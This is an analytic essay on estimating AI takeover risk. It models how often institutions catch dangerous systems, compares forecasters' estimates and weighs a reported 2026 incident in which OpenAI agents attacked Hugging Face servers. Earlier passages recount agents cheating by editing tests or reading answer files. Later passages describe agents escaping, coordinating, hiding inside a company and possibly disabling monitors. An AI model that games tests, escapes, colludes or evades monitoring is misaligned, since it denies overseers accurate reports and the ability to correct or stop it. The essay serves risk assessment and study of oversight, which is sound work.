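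Safeguards that start separately often depend on the same person's decision. An engineer, an outside evaluator and a whistleblower may each find a different sign of danger, but all three may have to persuade the same executive. The chance that at least one report reaches the executive is 1 − (1 − 0.8³)³, or about 88%. The chance that the executive then acts, and does so in time, is 0.8², or 64%. The overall chance of catching the dangerous system is therefore about 57%.

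| Arrangement | Chance of a catch | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 33% | 6.7% |
| Three channels that fail together | 33% | 6.7% |
| Three channels that depend on the same executive | 57% | 4.3% |
| Three independent channels | 70% | 3.0% |

If only one executive can halt the system, even an unlimited number of reports could not raise the chance of catching the danger above 64%, but adding a second body with its own power to halt the system could. In 2026, no US law clearly gave an outside body that power over frontier training runs, so a new hotline for reports would have helped less than its designers might hope.

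This model also allows double counting. Someone might arrive at the 10% by assuming that safety teams will find and repair most faults before a system can attempt anything. The 10% then already reflects those repairs, so they cannot also count as one of the three channels.

### What earlier failures add

Gradualists can object that the model starts too late, because weaker systems would fail first. Suppose five weaker systems show the same fault, and one channel has a chance to catch each of them. If every catch led developers to remove the fault for good, the fault would have a 0.67⁵, or about 14%, chance of surviving all five, and the risk of takeover would fall from 6.7% to 0.9%. Someone who expects many warning shots and expects developers to learn from them can therefore reasonably be much more confident than the single-attempt model suggests.

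Most of that reduction depends on developers repairing the cause. If they do so after only one catch in four, the risk is 4.4%. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI repaired its server but not the cause of the agents' behaviour.

Earlier failures can even raise the risk if none of them does visible harm, because staff may learn to ignore the sign, as shuttle engineers learned to accept damaged O-rings. If this lowers the chance of recognition from 80% to 40%, the channel catches only 16% of dangerous attempts, and the risk rises to 8.4%.

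### Systems that hide well

Success at catching careless systems may not carry over to systems that conceal what they are doing. If a concealing system leaves a usable sign 10% of the time instead of 80%, one channel catches it about 4% of the time and three independent channels about 12%. The takeover risk is then 9.6% with one channel and 8.8% with three. A developer could catch hundreds of careless systems without learning whether the 10% figure is right, because none of those systems tried to hide.

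One reply is that some systems would reveal themselves by acting too soon. Suppose 1,000 systems are secretly preparing to take over, and each estimates how long it needs. If the correct answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, the system with the shortest estimate would typically act after about three and a half years, fail, and alert people to the rest. With only three systems, the first to act would typically wait more than eight years.

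This argument depends on the systems making different mistakes. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, and copies would tend to misjudge their chances in the same way. A thousand copies might therefore provide little more warning than one system. The argument is stronger if several developers build quite different systems.

### What forecasters disagree about

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, to judge Carlsmith's premises.

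| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous systems. Their first three figures multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. They were far more optimistic about what would happen next. Their figures for the fourth and fifth premises multiply to about 1.3%, against his 26%. (Their six figures multiply to only 0.2%, because a group's typical answers to separate questions need not multiply to its typical answer for the whole.)

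Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after people start using these systems, when institutions matter. Trust in institutions may not explain all of it, because a superforecaster might also doubt that any AI could overpower humanity.

Individual reviewers differed more widely. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the fifth premise 95% and put the overall risk at 65%. He was pessimistic about society's response and observed that much of the optimism depended on warning shots. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fifth premise 20% and put the overall risk at 0.5%. He thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems deceived people together for a long time. If Aschenbrenner had adopted Kokotajlo's 95%, his overall estimate would have risen only to about 2.5%. The two reviewers also disagreed about other things, including how soon powerful AI would arrive.

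### Sceptics and worried experts

Researchers connected with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds by much.

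To find out why, the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

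Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance does not explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how adequately society will respond to the danger

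They did not measure how much of the gap came from the last one, but some participants' revisions suggest the size of its effect. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates during the study, and three of the six cited the reaction of policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20%, and the third from 21% to 18%. These three cut their estimates by between a seventh and a half because society seemed to be taking AI more seriously.

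The third participant expected the EU and the United States to adopt rules that would reduce the risk. The EU's rules have since come into force, but by December 2026 the US federal government had mainly a voluntary accord.

Participants also estimated the risk if particular events happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk each person's answers implied if the event did not happen.

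| Event by 2030 | Worried group: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development for at least six months | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| An international AI safety body includes the United States and China | 17% / 22% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| The United States requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
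| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

These figures do not show how much each event would itself change the risk. An enforced pause, for example, might reduce the risk, but it would also reveal that governments were willing to act. Even so, the worried group saw a large difference between stopping development and only testing the resulting systems. The sceptics' estimates hardly changed because they saw so little risk to begin with.

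The groups' views on warning shots were harder to interpret. Participants estimated the risk if AI killed people in two incidents, the second deadlier than the first. The worried group's median rose to 37% in quick answers meant to take about ten minutes, but fell to 17% when the question was written more carefully and participants had about an hour for each answer. Such incidents would show that AI was dangerous and might also force governments to respond, and the group apparently weighed these effects differently in the two exercises. The sceptics' median rose both times, to 1.3% in the longer exercise.

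The study's definition of catastrophe excludes some AI takeovers, so these numbers don't fully measure takeover risk. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years, but not a world in which people live comfortably under AI rule. One worried participant lowered an estimate of existential catastrophe because they had shifted some of that probability to AI takeover. The study also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some participants might welcome that change, but the answers suggest that many sceptics expected institutions to have centuries to adapt.

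The researchers chose only 22 participants, selecting them for their opposing views, so the study is more useful for explaining the disagreement than for estimating the risk. Rosenberg (2025) later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

A September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament gave reason to trust the forecasters less on timing. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the experts had underestimated progress too. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. Faster progress leaves institutions less time to respond, so anyone who trusted them because they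 expected slow progress should now be less confident, although this error does not show that the forecasters were also wrong about society's response.

### How people revised their views after July 2026

All these forecasts came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, not hundreds working together. In an essay that Platformer quoted, she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

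Cotra meant the 50% as a comparison, not a probability. She was measuring the attack against the cheating that people had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or read answer files. She argued that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. At the end of August, she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months.

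She did not predict a takeover within those six months. The hidden agents would first have to bring newer models into their group and weaken the company's monitoring. The company would have to keep giving them work until they controlled the development of its AI, and governments and armies would have to come to depend on the same systems. People could intervene at any of these points. However, an early success would make later ones easier, especially if the agents had disabled the monitors, so a sceptic could not treat each point as an independent chance to stop them.

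Cotra's assessment deserves weight because she helped examine the evidence and published what surprised her. But she had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years before the attack, and her essay gave no probability of takeover, so readers cannot tell from it how much her estimate changed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up lasting hidden operations inside OpenAI after 12 July, as The Peak reported in *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*. That claim is true but weak, because the evidence is also consistent with the agents having failed. The evidence is a better reason to search for hidden agents than to raise estimates of takeover risk.

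The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued in *'Warning shots' for AI* that events were now bearing out once-theoretical arguments, and that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It had ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so its alarm shows little about whether the attack persuaded anyone new. The reaction of an OpenAI researcher known as Roon is more informative. Roon seemed "spooked", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

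The clearest dissent came from security analysts at Recorded Future, who warned in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that inflated claims about AI were obscuring the lessons of such events. The company sells security services and published the article in a series on AI hype. It agreed that security teams should be on alert, though not for OpenAI's reasons, and that they must guard against autonomous systems acting outside their expected limits.

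If Recorded Future is right that the failure was one of governance, there is less reason for alarm about what the agents could do. But a governance failure weakens the argument that institutions would catch a dangerous system, because that argument relies on good governance. A sceptic who accepts this diagnosis could reasonably assign a lower probability to Carlsmith's third premise and a higher one to the fifth.

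One of the events in the FRI study may also have happened. In that event, a developer tries to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after at least one instance of "power-seeking behavior". After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model, which it described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model of that size almost certainly cost more than $10 million. It is debatable whether seizing control of servers to cheat on a test counts as power-seeking.

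If the attack does count, the median sceptic had given such an event only a 5% chance of happening by 2030. Going by the groups' own conditional forecasts, the sceptics' median would then rise from 0.12% at the end of the study to 0.20%, and the worried group's from 20% to 30%, so the two groups would still be far apart.

### Which evidence should move an estimate

An observation should change an estimate only if it is more likely under one view than under the other. In the earlier example, strong institutions catch a given danger 70% of the time and weak ones 33%, and the two are equally likely before any observation. The total risk was 6.1%.

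OpenAI missed three signs of trouble before the attack. If the misses were independent, strong institutions would miss all three 3% of the time and weak ones 30%. That would raise the chance that institutions are weak to 92% and the total risk to 9.9%. But the misses probably had a shared cause, so it is safer to count them as one, which raises the chance that institutions are weak to 69% and the total risk to 7.9%.

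On 20 September OpenAI's monitor detected an escape and the company stopped the run. Counting this as one catch brings the chance of weak institutions back to 51% and the risk to 6.2%. It probably deserves less weight, because OpenAI was by then watching for this kind of escape under close public scrutiny. These totals are illustrations based on Carlsmith's 2021 figures, but each change would go in the same direction with other reasonable numbers.

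Some evidence would be much more informative than another announcement or another clean test.

| Observation | Direction for takeover risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer finds nearly all the break-ins that outsiders secretly planted in its records | Down | The total is known, so the success rate is too |
| Monitors repeatedly expose models that researchers trained to hide | Down | It tests detection against concealment |
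| Developers remove the cause of a fault, and it stays absent from later models that have a real opportunity to misbehave | Down | Catches are leading to lasting repairs |
| A developer overrules its own staff and resumes a dangerous run | Up | The action step fails even after a clear report |
| Investigators discover by accident that agents hid inside a company for months | Up | Agents can hide, and the planned safeguards missed them |
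| Ordinary monitoring finds nothing | Hardly any change | A safe system and a well-hidden one produce the same result |

A single event can raise one part of the estimate and lower another. If monitors catch a model that tried to hide, this is evidence that models do hide, which supports Carlsmith's third premise, and that monitors can sometimes find them, which counts against the fifth. The overall estimate could rise or fall, depending on which was the bigger surprise. People who already expected models to hide should mostly be reassured, while people who thought it unlikely may have good reason to worry more.
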